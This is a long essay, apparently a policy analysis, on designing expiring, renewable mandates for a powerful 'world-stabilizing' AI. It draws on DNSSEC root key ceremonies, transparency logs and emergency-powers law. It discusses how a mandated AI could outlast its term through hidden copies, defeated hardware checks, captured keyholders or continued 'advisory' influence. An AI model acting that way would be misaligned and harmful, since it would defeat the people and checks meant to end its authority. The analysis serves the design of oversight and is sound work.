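| No secret renewal exists | That a public log contains no other renewal | Whether the hardware accepts only logged renewals |
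| The AI stopped after a lapse | Very little | Data centres, their power use, and anywhere that could hide a copy |

Nobody has tried a public renewal with an AI, but engineers have run one for the internet's domain name system since 2010. Volunteers from many countries take part, and the signatures it produces expire within weeks.

### The internet's quarterly renewal

When someone types in a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up which machine to contact in the internet's directory, the domain name system (DNS). It starts from a file called the root zone, which lists where to find the directories for .org, .uk and every other ending. DNS originally had no protection against forged answers. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that resolvers can check, and every chain of signatures leads back to a single key for the root.

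ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half of the root key and uses it only to approve other keys. The American company Verisign uses a working key to sign the contents of the root zone, and resolvers accept this key only with a current signature from ICANN.

IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the DNS root, limits each signature to 21 days in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). In *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023), Duane Wessels of Verisign explains that ICANN covers three months at a time with nine overlapping signatures. For the last quarter of 2022, the first ran from 1 to 22 October and the last from 20 December to 10 January. If ICANN had signed nothing more, resolvers that check DNSSEC would have started rejecting the root's answers on 10 January. ICANN's approval expires unless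 renewed, as an AI's mandate would.

ICANN keeps copies of the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site the key is inside tamper-resistant devices in a locked safe. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and three of them are needed to use the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the current 14 officers, who come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign can serve. Seven more volunteers hold cards for restoring the key from an encrypted backup if all the devices fail, and five of them are needed to restore it. All seven have to prove each year that they still have their cards.

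At each signing session, which ICANN calls a ceremony, staff follow a published script. They take a device out of the safe and start a laptop from a disc that nobody can alter. The officers unlock deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device. The laptop displays the start and end date of each signature Verisign has requested, along with a fingerprint of the request, converted into 32 English words. A Verisign employee reads out the words from Verisign's own copy ("ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur" and so on) while everyone compares them with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

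Bybit's signers had no such comparison when hackers swapped the transaction the signers thought they were approving. Reading the words aloud would expose a swapped request, as long as the laptop displays the fingerprint of the file it actually signs. ICANN publishes the laptop's software so outsiders can look for tampering.

ICANN also broadcasts each ceremony live. For the latest one, held in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides footage from three audit cameras, the script with the participants' notes, and the computer logs. The logs cover four signing runs. Their labels indicate that one goes ahead with a change of root key, one extends the current phase, and two back out in different ways. ICANN apparently prepared for several outcomes, so some of these signatures may never be needed. Spare approvals are a risk, but the published logs let anyone see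 that these exist.

### Volunteers who can watch but not refuse

The crypto officers have less power than the three-of-seven rule suggests. Their keys open boxes inside ICANN's buildings, and the policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smart card. If too few officers can attend and time is running out, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the boxes on camera and sign.

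The procedure is for officers who are unavailable and doesn't mention officers who refuse, but a drill would open the box of either. Under the rules, any five officers at a site can block a signature, yet ICANN has the physical means to go ahead without them.

This is less of a flaw than it sounds. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, explained in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that ICANN designed the system mainly to prevent undetected access. ICANN can replace the key if it discovers that someone has misused it. The officers mainly serve to tell the rest of the internet that nothing improper happened.

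An end date restrains an AI only if its keyholders can refuse to renew it, so they would need to do more than observe the renewal. They would have to keep their shares of the key somewhere the AI's operators couldn't physically break into.

### What happened in 2020

ICANN held only two ceremonies in 2020, and both were difficult. On 11 February, the day before the first was due, staff in El Segundo were upgrading the locks on a safe when it failed to open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move. Davies reports that a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off anti-burglary mechanisms. ICANN held the ceremony on 15 February and published the repair footage with the other records in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). The delay did no harm because ICANN was signing for April to June, which was still weeks away.

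By the next ceremony, planned for April, the pandemic had stopped most of the volunteers from travelling. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that DNSSEC would stop working in July without new signatures, causing widespread failures across the internet. The board approved four options, to be tried in order:

- Hold the ceremony as planned.
- Hold it with volunteers who lived in the United States.
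- Hold it with staff from the Los Angeles area.
- Suspend signing, and try to persuade resolver operators everywhere to turn off DNSSEC checks before the old signatures expired.

ICANN used the third option. On 23 April, seven staff members performed the ceremony in El Segundo. Four volunteer officers, who had sent their credentials to four people in Los Angeles, took part by video and could interrupt if something looked wrong. Sergey Myasoedov had warned on a mailing list in March that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in their role.

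The staff also signed nine months of approvals instead of three, so that ICANN wouldn't need another ceremony until about February 2021. IANA's policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but on the usual schedule the last of these signatures would expire about 350 days after the ceremony. An internal ICANN committee had changed the rules on 6 April to allow this, and the board gave its approval ten days later.

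In effect, ICANN pre-signed two renewals. It stored the extra signatures and released them one quarter at a time, but an officer who became worried in September could not object by skipping a ceremony, because none was held. ICANN kept the internet's directory working by suspending the regular check on the key. This was probably the right decision, given what a lapse would have done.

ICANN consulted the volunteers, an outside auditor and several engineering groups, and anyone could watch the ceremony. But it had no formal duty to consult the public, and outsiders had no vote. IANA (2026) has since reported sixteen consecutive outside audits of the root key with no exceptions, including the audit covering 2020. Auditors check whether an organisation followed its rules, and ICANN had changed its rules before it signed.

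### The key change of October 2026

A ceremony extends the approval of Verisign's key, but ICANN also occasionally replaces the root key itself. It first did this in October 2018 and did it again on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the switch as planned and was investigating reports that the change had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

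Resolvers had a long time to prepare, since ICANN began publishing the new key alongside the old one in January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Many resolvers update automatically and will trust a new key after it has appeared, signed by the old key, for 30 days. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone in March.

ICANN can't force anyone to accept a new root key, because each resolver's operator decides which keys to trust and could refuse one meant for a corrupt purpose. Whoever chooses the public key in an AI's hardware controls every later renewal, so the public would want a similar chance to object before a new key took effect. But only one set of hardware would have to accept the AI's new key, while ICANN depends on resolvers run by many organisations.

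### How a public log works

A broadcast lets people watch one ceremony, but it can't show them that nobody held another in secret. Engineers worked on a similar problem with website certificates. A company that issues them might mistakenly give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, and the bank would have no way of knowing.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a system in which issuers submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers can reject any certificate that arrives without evidence of submission. A bank can then search the logs for certificates for its website that it didn't request. The logs make it hard to use a bad certificate unnoticed, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one.

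The same method could work for renewals. Suppose a log contains seven of them. The operator runs each one through a hash function to get a fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in stages until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. To prove that renewal 4 is in the log, the operator needs to supply only three other fingerprints, which an observer combines as follows:

- Renewal 4 with renewal 3, to get the fingerprint of that pair
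- That pair with renewals 1 and 2, to get the fingerprint of the first four
- The first four with renewals 5 to 7, to get the fingerprint of the whole log

If the result matches the fingerprint the operator has published, renewal 4 is in the log. Even in a log of a million entries, 20 fingerprints would be enough to check an entry.

Observers can also check that the operator hasn't deleted or altered earlier renewals. Suppose someone saved the log's fingerprint when it had four renewals, and it now has seven. The operator supplies a fingerprint of renewals 5 to 7, which should combine with the saved one to give the log's current fingerprint. If the operator had tampered with any of the first four renewals, the result wouldn't match, and it would be practically impossible to find a false fingerprint for renewals 5 to 7 that made it match.

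### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, a public one in which the AI's mandate ends in 2050 and one for the AI's hardware that includes a renewal until 2060. Each log would pass both tests because each is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't catch this, so users still have to trust the operator.

Observers can compare fingerprints to check whether the operator has shown them different versions of the log. If two observers have different fingerprints for a log of the same length, the operator has misled at least one of them. Because the operator signs every fingerprint, the observers can prove this to anyone.

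Programs called witnesses make this comparison automatically. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a log's new fingerprint only after checking that it is consistent with the fingerprints the witness signed before. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets software require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before it trusts a proof that an entry is in the log.

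A larger quorum makes it harder for an operator to get two versions signed. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by different custodians. If the AI's hardware required signatures from eight of them, the operator would need only one corrupt witness. Seven honest witnesses would sign one version, the other seven would sign the second, and the corrupt witness would sign both. With n witnesses and t required signatures, the operator needs at least 2t − n corrupt witnesses, so requiring 11 of the 15 signatures would raise the minimum from one to seven.

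But any five witnesses could then prevent a renewal by not signing, which would give them the same opportunity as the keyholders to demand concessions. They would have a weaker excuse for refusing, though, because a keyholder can have good reasons to refuse, while a witness has no reason to reject a log that passes the test unless there is a technical fault. A board would also need witnesses that are independent of one another. The 15 devices in the current network don't provide 15 independent checks, because one team, TrustFabric, runs the network.

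### Hardware that accepts only logged renewals

The AI's hardware could store the public keys of the board and the witnesses, together with the last fingerprint of the log it accepted. Before adding a new term, it would check that:

- enough keyholders had signed the renewal
- the log contained the renewal
- the log still contained everything in the version it had last accepted
- enough witnesses had signed the log's new fingerprint

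Suppose a coalition has captured six keyholders and wants to renew the mandate in secret. If it keeps the renewal out of the log, the hardware rejects it. If it puts the renewal in a private version of the log, it can't get enough witness signatures. If it uses the public log, everyone can see the renewal. The same rule would expose the secret extensions that Aarne and Petrie worry about for AI chips.

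All of this assumes that the hardware works as described and that no copy of the AI runs anywhere else. A hidden flaw might let the operators reset the clock, or someone might have copied the AI onto ordinary chips, where it could run without renewal. The log can't rule out either problem, so inspectors would have to check for both. This would be difficult, and they would have to do much of it before the first term began, while they could still take the hardware apart.

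The AI's hardware would also need to be stricter than a web browser. In Certificate Transparency, a log can answer a new submission with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate. Browsers can accept that promise. If the operator breaks it, somebody may find out later, but an AI could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Filippo Valsorda notes that software in newer systems checks a proof that the entry is in the log. An AI's hardware should check for the same kind of proof.

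Somebody also has to read the log. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to security cameras that nobody watches, which are useful only for working out afterwards how a theft happened. A log of ten-year renewals would take minutes to read, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether an entry was genuine. Only a keyholder can say whether they signed a renewal, just as only the bank can say whether it requested a certificate.

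Each keyholder could spot a forgery of their own signature if they all signed separately, but not if their signatures were combined into one, as in FROST. People reading the log would also need time to react, so the hardware could reject any renewal that hadn't been there for, say, 90 days.

### Proving that the AI has stopped

If the end date passes and the log contains no renewal, the public knows that the AI should have stopped, but it is much harder to find out whether it did.

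Chips could send signed reports of what they are running, as flexHEG chips are meant to. But a lack of reports wouldn't prove that a chip had shut down, because its operator could have disconnected it and kept it running. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and heat, check the seals on its chips, or remove the chips. This would work for known buildings, but it couldn't rule out a copy somewhere else, which the AI would have had years to make.

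ICANN has the same problem on a small scale when it retires a root key. Witnesses can watch staff destroy the private key at each site, as ICANN's policy requires, but they can't rule out a copy made years earlier. A surviving copy hardly matters, though, because ICANN also revokes the key, and resolvers that have received the revocation will ignore anything signed with that key.

An AI can still do harm after people stop trusting it, but designers could make some of its powers depend on a current mandate. Its robots, satellites and inspection systems could each check the log and reject the AI's commands once the mandate has lapsed. A hidden copy would keep its intelligence and any equipment it had secretly acquired, but it would lose control of the official machines. The designers would have to build these checks into every machine the AI controlled and keep the AI from redesigning the machines.

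### Who could act on the evidence

When a resolver finds that a signature has expired, it rejects the answer without needing anyone's permission, so checking the signature and acting on the result are almost the same thing. A citizen who discovers that an AI's renewal is invalid can't reject the AI's authority in the same way.

With certificates, somebody else has to act when a bad one is found in the logs. Laurie and colleagues leave this outside their standard, though they mention that a website's owner can ask the issuer to revoke the certificate or ask for the issuer to be removed from browsers' lists of trusted issuers. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for google.com without permission. After further violations came to light, Google made its Chrome browser stop trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. Google could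 do this because it controlled a widely used browser, while a small business with the same evidence would have had to ask for help.

Evidence against a world-stabilizing AI would matter only if someone who saw the evidence also controlled something the AI or its keyholders needed. Four honest keyholders could refuse the next renewal. A country that hosted the data centres could shut them down by cutting off their electricity, if they had no backup power. A court could order a shutdown, which would work if the operators obeyed. Voters could remove a government that held a key, though perhaps not until the next election. All of these would be less likely to work after the AI had spent years strengthening the people who renewed it.

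El Salvador's deputies vote publicly each month on whether to extend the state of exception. They could end it, but they keep extending it even though they know about the reported abuses, so secrecy is not what keeps it in force.

People can also explain evidence away. ICANN's records for April 2020 show approvals signed far in advance, volunteers missing from the room, their credentials in the hands of staff, and a rule changed less than three weeks earlier. A captured board would leave much the same records. ICANN's explanation was convincing because everyone could see that there was a pandemic. The keyholders of a world-stabilizing AI might cite an emergency that only the AI had detected. They could blame a missing log entry on a software fault or unexpected electricity use on maintenance, or dismiss a leaked video as an AI forgery. Plan A describes possible failures in which the monitoring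 works but officials approve weak safety arguments because they want the project to succeed.

It helps to decide in advance how to respond to each piece of evidence. Davies admits that ICANN hadn't clearly defined when its disaster procedures should begin, so it set deadlines during the pandemic. If ICANN couldn't hold a ceremony with American volunteers by 8 May, it would resort to one with only staff. If even that hadn't happened by 19 June, it would consider suspending DNSSEC. An AI's designers could write similar triggers into the mandate. For example, if inspectors couldn't enter a data centre for a week, the host country would have to cut its power. But a host country that wanted to stop the AI could then do so by locking the inspectors out.

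## Can the rules make each further renewal harder to obtain?

Under the rules considered so far, an AI's tenth renewal takes no more signatures than its first. Designers could instead raise the requirement each time, so that an AI could stay in power for decades only with overwhelming support. They could also limit the number of renewals, or reduce what each one grants.

### Ackerman's escalator

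After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that renewing emergency powers should require increasingly large legislative majorities. He expected more attacks and feared that governments would respond with powers they never gave up. Under his plan, a president or prime minister could use emergency powers without legislative approval for one week, or for two if the legislature wasn't in session. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of legislators approved them for two or three months. After that, the first two-month extension would require 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

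Ackerman called this rule a "supermajoritarian escalator". The required majority would reach 80% after about seven months. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he wrote that he was not committed to the exact figures.

Ackerman thought modern societies were too divided for 80% of legislators to keep agreeing, unless attacks continued. A leader who would soon need the opposition's votes would also have a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators afraid to oppose an emergency just after an attack could vote for it twice and then oppose it. But Ackerman saw that the same leader would be more tempted to hide abuses, so he wanted opposition parties to have a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The operators of a world-stabilizing AI would have the same temptation, which would grow with every extra signature they needed.

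South Africa's constitution raises the vote needed to keep extending a state of emergency. A majority of the National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, but each further extension requires a 60% vote. Ackerman called this a breakthrough, but noted that the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, enough to pass extensions on its own.

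He didn't think terrorism could destroy an established democracy, so a country could risk letting its emergency powers lapse a little early. He allowed that sweeping powers might be a plausible response to a threat to a country's existence. The case for a world-stabilizing AI starts from a threat of that kind, which makes an early lapse much more dangerous.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objected to Ackerman's proposal even for terrorism. They expected the threat to be more or less constant, so a government might need narrow powers that lasted. Ackerman's proposal offered broad powers and was "short when it needs to be long". Terrorists could also learn from a published timetable how long to wait. If another attack followed, people would conclude that the last emergency rules had failed and would write weaker protections into the next ones.

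Tribe and Gudridge also doubted that rising majorities would make legislators more careful. Citing Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions, they argued that people often suppress their doubts when most others seem to agree, and that like-minded groups drift towards extremes. Repeated votes might therefore lead undecided legislators to join the majority. They admitted that nobody could know this in advance.

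### The escalator with nine keys

Suppose each of the nine keyholders has an 80% chance of favouring each renewal, regardless of what the others think or how anyone voted before. If five signatures are always enough, the AI gets five renewals in a row about 91% of the time. If the number required rises by one with each renewal, from five to nine, it gets all five only about 4% of the time.

| Renewal | Signatures needed | Smallest group that can block it | Chance of approval | Chance the mandate has survived so far | The same, if reluctance halves each time |
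|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 5 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2nd | 6 | 4 | 91% | 90% | 97% |
| 3rd | 7 | 3 | 74% | 66% | 96% |
| 4th | 8 | 2 | 44% | 29% | 94% |
| 5th | 9 | 1 | 13% | 4% | 84% |

Under Ackerman's own percentages, rounded up to whole keyholders, successive renewals would require five, six, seven and then eight signatures, and every later one would require eight. Five renewals in a row would then succeed about 13% of the time.

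The last column, which applies the earlier halving assumption to each keyholder's 20% chance of refusing, is less encouraging. The mandate survives all five renewals 84% of the time, because the strict requirements take effect after keyholders have lost most of their reluctance. If the board instead needed seven signatures for the first renewal, eight for the second and nine from then on, only about 26% of mandates would survive all five. But more than a quarter would end at the first renewal, when the danger might be greatest.

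Raising the vote required for each renewal helps only while enough independent people remain to refuse. Without them, an escalator could fail completely. El Salvador's latest extension passed with 95% of the Assembly, well above Ackerman's highest requirement, and the Reichstag voted unanimously to extend Hitler's powers in 1937.

Designers would also have to stop the board from getting around the schedule. Any five shares of a five-of-nine key are enough to reconstruct the key, even if the rules later require more signatures. The AI's hardware would therefore need a different key for each step or a way to count separate signatures. It would also need a record of past renewals that nobody could reset. The term length would have to be fixed too, since five keyholders could otherwise approve a fifty-year term at the first and easiest vote.

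The schedule needs protection too. Ackerman points out that Poland forbids changes to its constitution, election laws and emergency laws during an emergency. An AI's board could likewise be barred from changing the renewal rules while a mandate is in force.

### What a higher requirement costs

Suppose the keyholders are honest, and each has an independent 80% chance of judging correctly whether the world still needs the AI. If renewal takes five of nine votes, the board makes the right decision 98% of the time, whether that means renewing the mandate or ending it. If renewal takes all nine votes, the board would almost never renew an AI the world no longer needed, but it would shut down one the world still needed 87% of the time.

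An escalator would therefore make a good board worse. It is worth having only if the keyholders are likely to be bribed, to become dependent on the AI, or to all make the same mistake. Designers can't know which kind of board they will get, but capping the requirement at eight signatures would at least keep one mistaken keyholder from ending the mandate.

The escalator also gives more leverage to anyone who waits. Blocking the first renewal takes five keyholders acting together, but by the fifth renewal, any one keyholder can do it. Ackerman wanted ever smaller minorities to have this power so that they could end an emergency that a majority was exploiting, but a keyholder with a veto can also sell it.

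In the earlier bargaining example, where a lapse would cost a keyholder 30 and everyone else 80, a single keyholder who could block renewal received 25 for signing. If all nine keyholders could block it and would each lose 30 from a lapse, Nash's solution would give each of them 5, and everyone else would pay 45 in total. A keyholder who wanted a favour would do best to sign the early renewals without complaint and ask for it at the last one. Nine separate demands would give the AI's supporters a strong reason to look for a way to avoid the vote.

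### A fixed number of renewals

A cap on renewals avoids this, because after the last permitted renewal a signature can't extend anything, so nobody can sell one. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60. Ackerman objected that the emergency has to end on schedule even if the danger hasn't passed. A government still facing an attack might then break the law, and he thought constitutions should avoid tempting it to. He preferred an escalator because an overwhelming majority could still extend the emergency.

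The Roman Republic had an even stricter rule. In a crisis, one of the two consuls who normally led the government could appoint someone else as dictator for six months, with no renewal. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years, none of whom stayed past the limit or used the office to appoint another dictator. Dictators depended on the Senate for money. The limit failed later, when generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a six-month limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

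New START, signed in 2010 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a recent example of a cap on renewal. It was to last ten years, and the two governments could then extend it for "no more than five years". They did so in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the New START treaty. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after its end date, but the United States didn't respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

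No new limits have followed. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable.

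A cap on renewals is supposed to make people prepare a replacement before time runs out. The United States and Russia didn't prepare one, but the cap may not have been the reason. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quoted Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, as saying that extending the treaty wouldn't have helped the United States even if it had been legal. He objected that the treaty covered Russia but not China. Even with the cap, the two countries could still have kept to the old limits voluntarily, as Russia had proposed.

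When New START expired, two governments became legally free to build more weapons. Everyone a world-stabilizing AI had been restraining would also be freer when its last term ended. A cap on renewals would therefore be dangerous unless people had a replacement ready. The cap might encourage them to prepare one, but New START's history is a reason not to count on that.

### Smaller powers, new boards and gaps

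The rules could also let the AI continue with less power. In *The Priority of Morality* (2004), David Cole accepted that Ackerman's escalator might end emergencies on time, but argued that it left open the harder question of what powers a government should have while they last. Tribe and Gudridge's preference for narrow but lasting powers is also consistent with this approach. For example, an AI might be allowed in its first term to inspect data centres and disable dangerous projects by force. After one renewal it could only inspect data centres and cut their electricity, and after two it could only inspect them and report what it found.

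Granting the AI less power at each renewal would fit well with an escalator. A lapse would then take less away, so a keyholder who can block renewal could charge less for signing. In the bargaining example, halving both sides' losses would halve the price of a signature, from 25 to 12.5. But the danger the AI guards against might grow while its powers shrank.

Limiting the AI's chips would not necessarily limit its abilities. Suppose each renewal halved the number of chips, but better software doubled what the AI could do with each chip every year (an invented rate). After ten years and one renewal, it could do about 500 times as much as at the start. The limits would have to cover the machines it controlled and what it could order them to do.

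The rules could also assign each renewal to a different body. Governments might decide the first, a random panel of citizens the second, and judges from many countries the third. Each new body would owe the AI nothing, but it would need its own key, and whoever installed that key could misuse it. New people won't necessarily reconsider the question, either, as the many presidents who renewed the Iran emergency showed. They would also know little about the AI and might have to rely on its operators for information.

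The last option is a mandatory gap between terms, during which the AI has to stay off. A gap would test whether the hardware could stop the AI, and would keep human agencies in practice. It would also expose the world at a time everyone knew in advance, which was Tribe and Gudridge's complaint about Ackerman's timetable. If the chance of catastrophe without the AI were 5% a year (also an invented figure), four one-year gaps between five terms would carry a combined risk of about 19%. Four one-week gaps would carry about 0.4%, if nobody prepared an attack for them.

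A gap would also reveal less about the danger than a board might hope. If the risk were 5% a year, a year without the AI would still pass quietly 95% of the time, and a board that took that quiet year as proof of safety would be wrong. A gap is a better test of whether the AI can be turned off than of whether the world still needs it.

### How long should each term be?

Short terms let a board stop a bad AI sooner and limit how much time a captured board can grant at each renewal. The escalator in the table would take fifty years to reach nine signatures with ten-year terms but five years with one-year terms, leaving the AI less time to win over its keyholders.

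More votes also mean more chances of a lapse. Under a constant five-of-nine rule, if each keyholder has an 80% chance of approving each renewal, a mandate survives five ten-year renewals 91% of the time but fifty one-year renewals only 37% of the time. These figures assume that the votes are independent, which is unlikely when the same people consider nearly the same evidence every year. After enough uneventful renewals, keyholders may stop reading the evidence.

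*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems should authorize each action of an ordinary AI agent, one that uses software tools on people's behalf, instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. This is practical because software can do much of the checking. Nine people who had to approve a world-stabilizing AI every day would have no time to investigate it and would probably start signing out of habit. The hardware could check routine limits constantly, while the keyholders met rarely enough to have time for a real review.

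A board might want the earliest terms to be the shortest, since it would know least about the AI then and would still be fairly independent of it. If terms grew longer as trust increased, supporters would need to win renewal votes less often just as the keyholders were becoming more dependent on the AI. Keeping terms short while raising the number of signatures required would avoid this, but would require more frequent bargaining.

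### Granting the same AI a new mandate

The simplest way around these rules is for the AI's supporters to let its mandate expire and grant a "new" one a minute later, with the same powers and no previous renewals. If a new mandate took only five signatures, the AI would never need more than five, however high the requirement for a renewal had risen. This would also defeat a cap on the number of renewals. In 2020 Russia amended its constitution so that Vladimir Putin's earlier terms no longer counted towards his term limit.

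In a footnote, Ackerman proposes that if an emergency ends when an extension would take 80% of the votes, declaring a new one also takes 80% at first. The requirement falls to 70% after two months, then to 60% and finally to a simple majority. A government therefore gains nothing by declaring a new emergency immediately, but a long break makes a new declaration easier.

The number of signatures the AI's board needs for renewal could rise by one after each approval and fall by one after each term without a mandate, staying between five and nine. If each keyholder still had an 80% chance of approving, the AI would have a mandate about half the time in the long run, because approvals would raise the requirement until the board refused, and refusals would lower it until the board approved. This would prevent continuous rule, but the world would have to keep adjusting to losing the AI and getting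 it back.

Another safeguard would be to require a new reason for each new mandate. Ackerman would let governments declare an emergency only after an actual attack, because security services can always warn that one is coming. This rule would prevent supporters of renewal from citing the same danger twice. But Tribe and Gudridge replied that powers to prevent an attack are more useful before it than after it. Waiting for a catastrophe would be even worse with AI, since it might leave nobody to grant the mandate.

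All these rules depend on deciding when a new mandate counts as a continuation of the old one. Designers could define this in several ways.

| A new mandate counts as a renewal if it has the same... | How supporters could evade the rule | What else the rule would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Model, identified by its exact weights | Change one number in the weights | Very little |
| Ancestry, including any AI copied from, trained by or designed by the old one | Hide the connection, or build a separate AI for the same job | Almost every later AI, if the old one had helped design them |
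| Operators | Transfer the AI to a new organisation | A safer AI from the same organisation |
| Powers | Divide the powers among several AIs | A safer AI that takes over the job |

A definition based on powers would be the hardest to evade. The count of renewals would carry over to any AI that takes over the power to stop dangerous projects worldwide. The rule should consider the combined powers of multiple AIs, so that supporters can't evade it by dividing the job among several of them. It should also cover a new mandate granted years later, or supporters could wait a month and start from zero.

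Hardware could enforce part of this. The robots and inspection systems the AI controlled could each store the number of past renewals and reject commands from any AI whose mandate had too few signatures for that number. But supporters could build new machines without this check, and no chip can judge whether two differently worded mandates grant the same power. People would have to decide that, and they shouldn't be the five keyholders who wanted the new mandate. A court might be better, as long as the AI's supporters couldn't choose its judges the way Bukele's party did.

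Supporters might also move the AI's powers outside the mandate. Tribe and Gudridge point out that measures like the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance soon after the September 11 attacks, can outlast any declared emergency, so a limit on emergencies wouldn't necessarily end them. An AI with no mandate could similarly keep much of its influence as an "adviser" to the police forces and armies that took over its machines, if they always followed its advice. The definition would therefore have to cover the power an AI has in practice as well as on paper.

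The one serious disadvantage of a strict definition is that keyholders might keep a flawed AI simply because replacing it was harder. A safer AI that inherited the old one's count might need nine signatures to take over. The rules could allow an easier replacement that left the end date and the count unchanged, so the new AI would serve out the rest of the term and the next renewal would take as many signatures as it would have taken for the old one.
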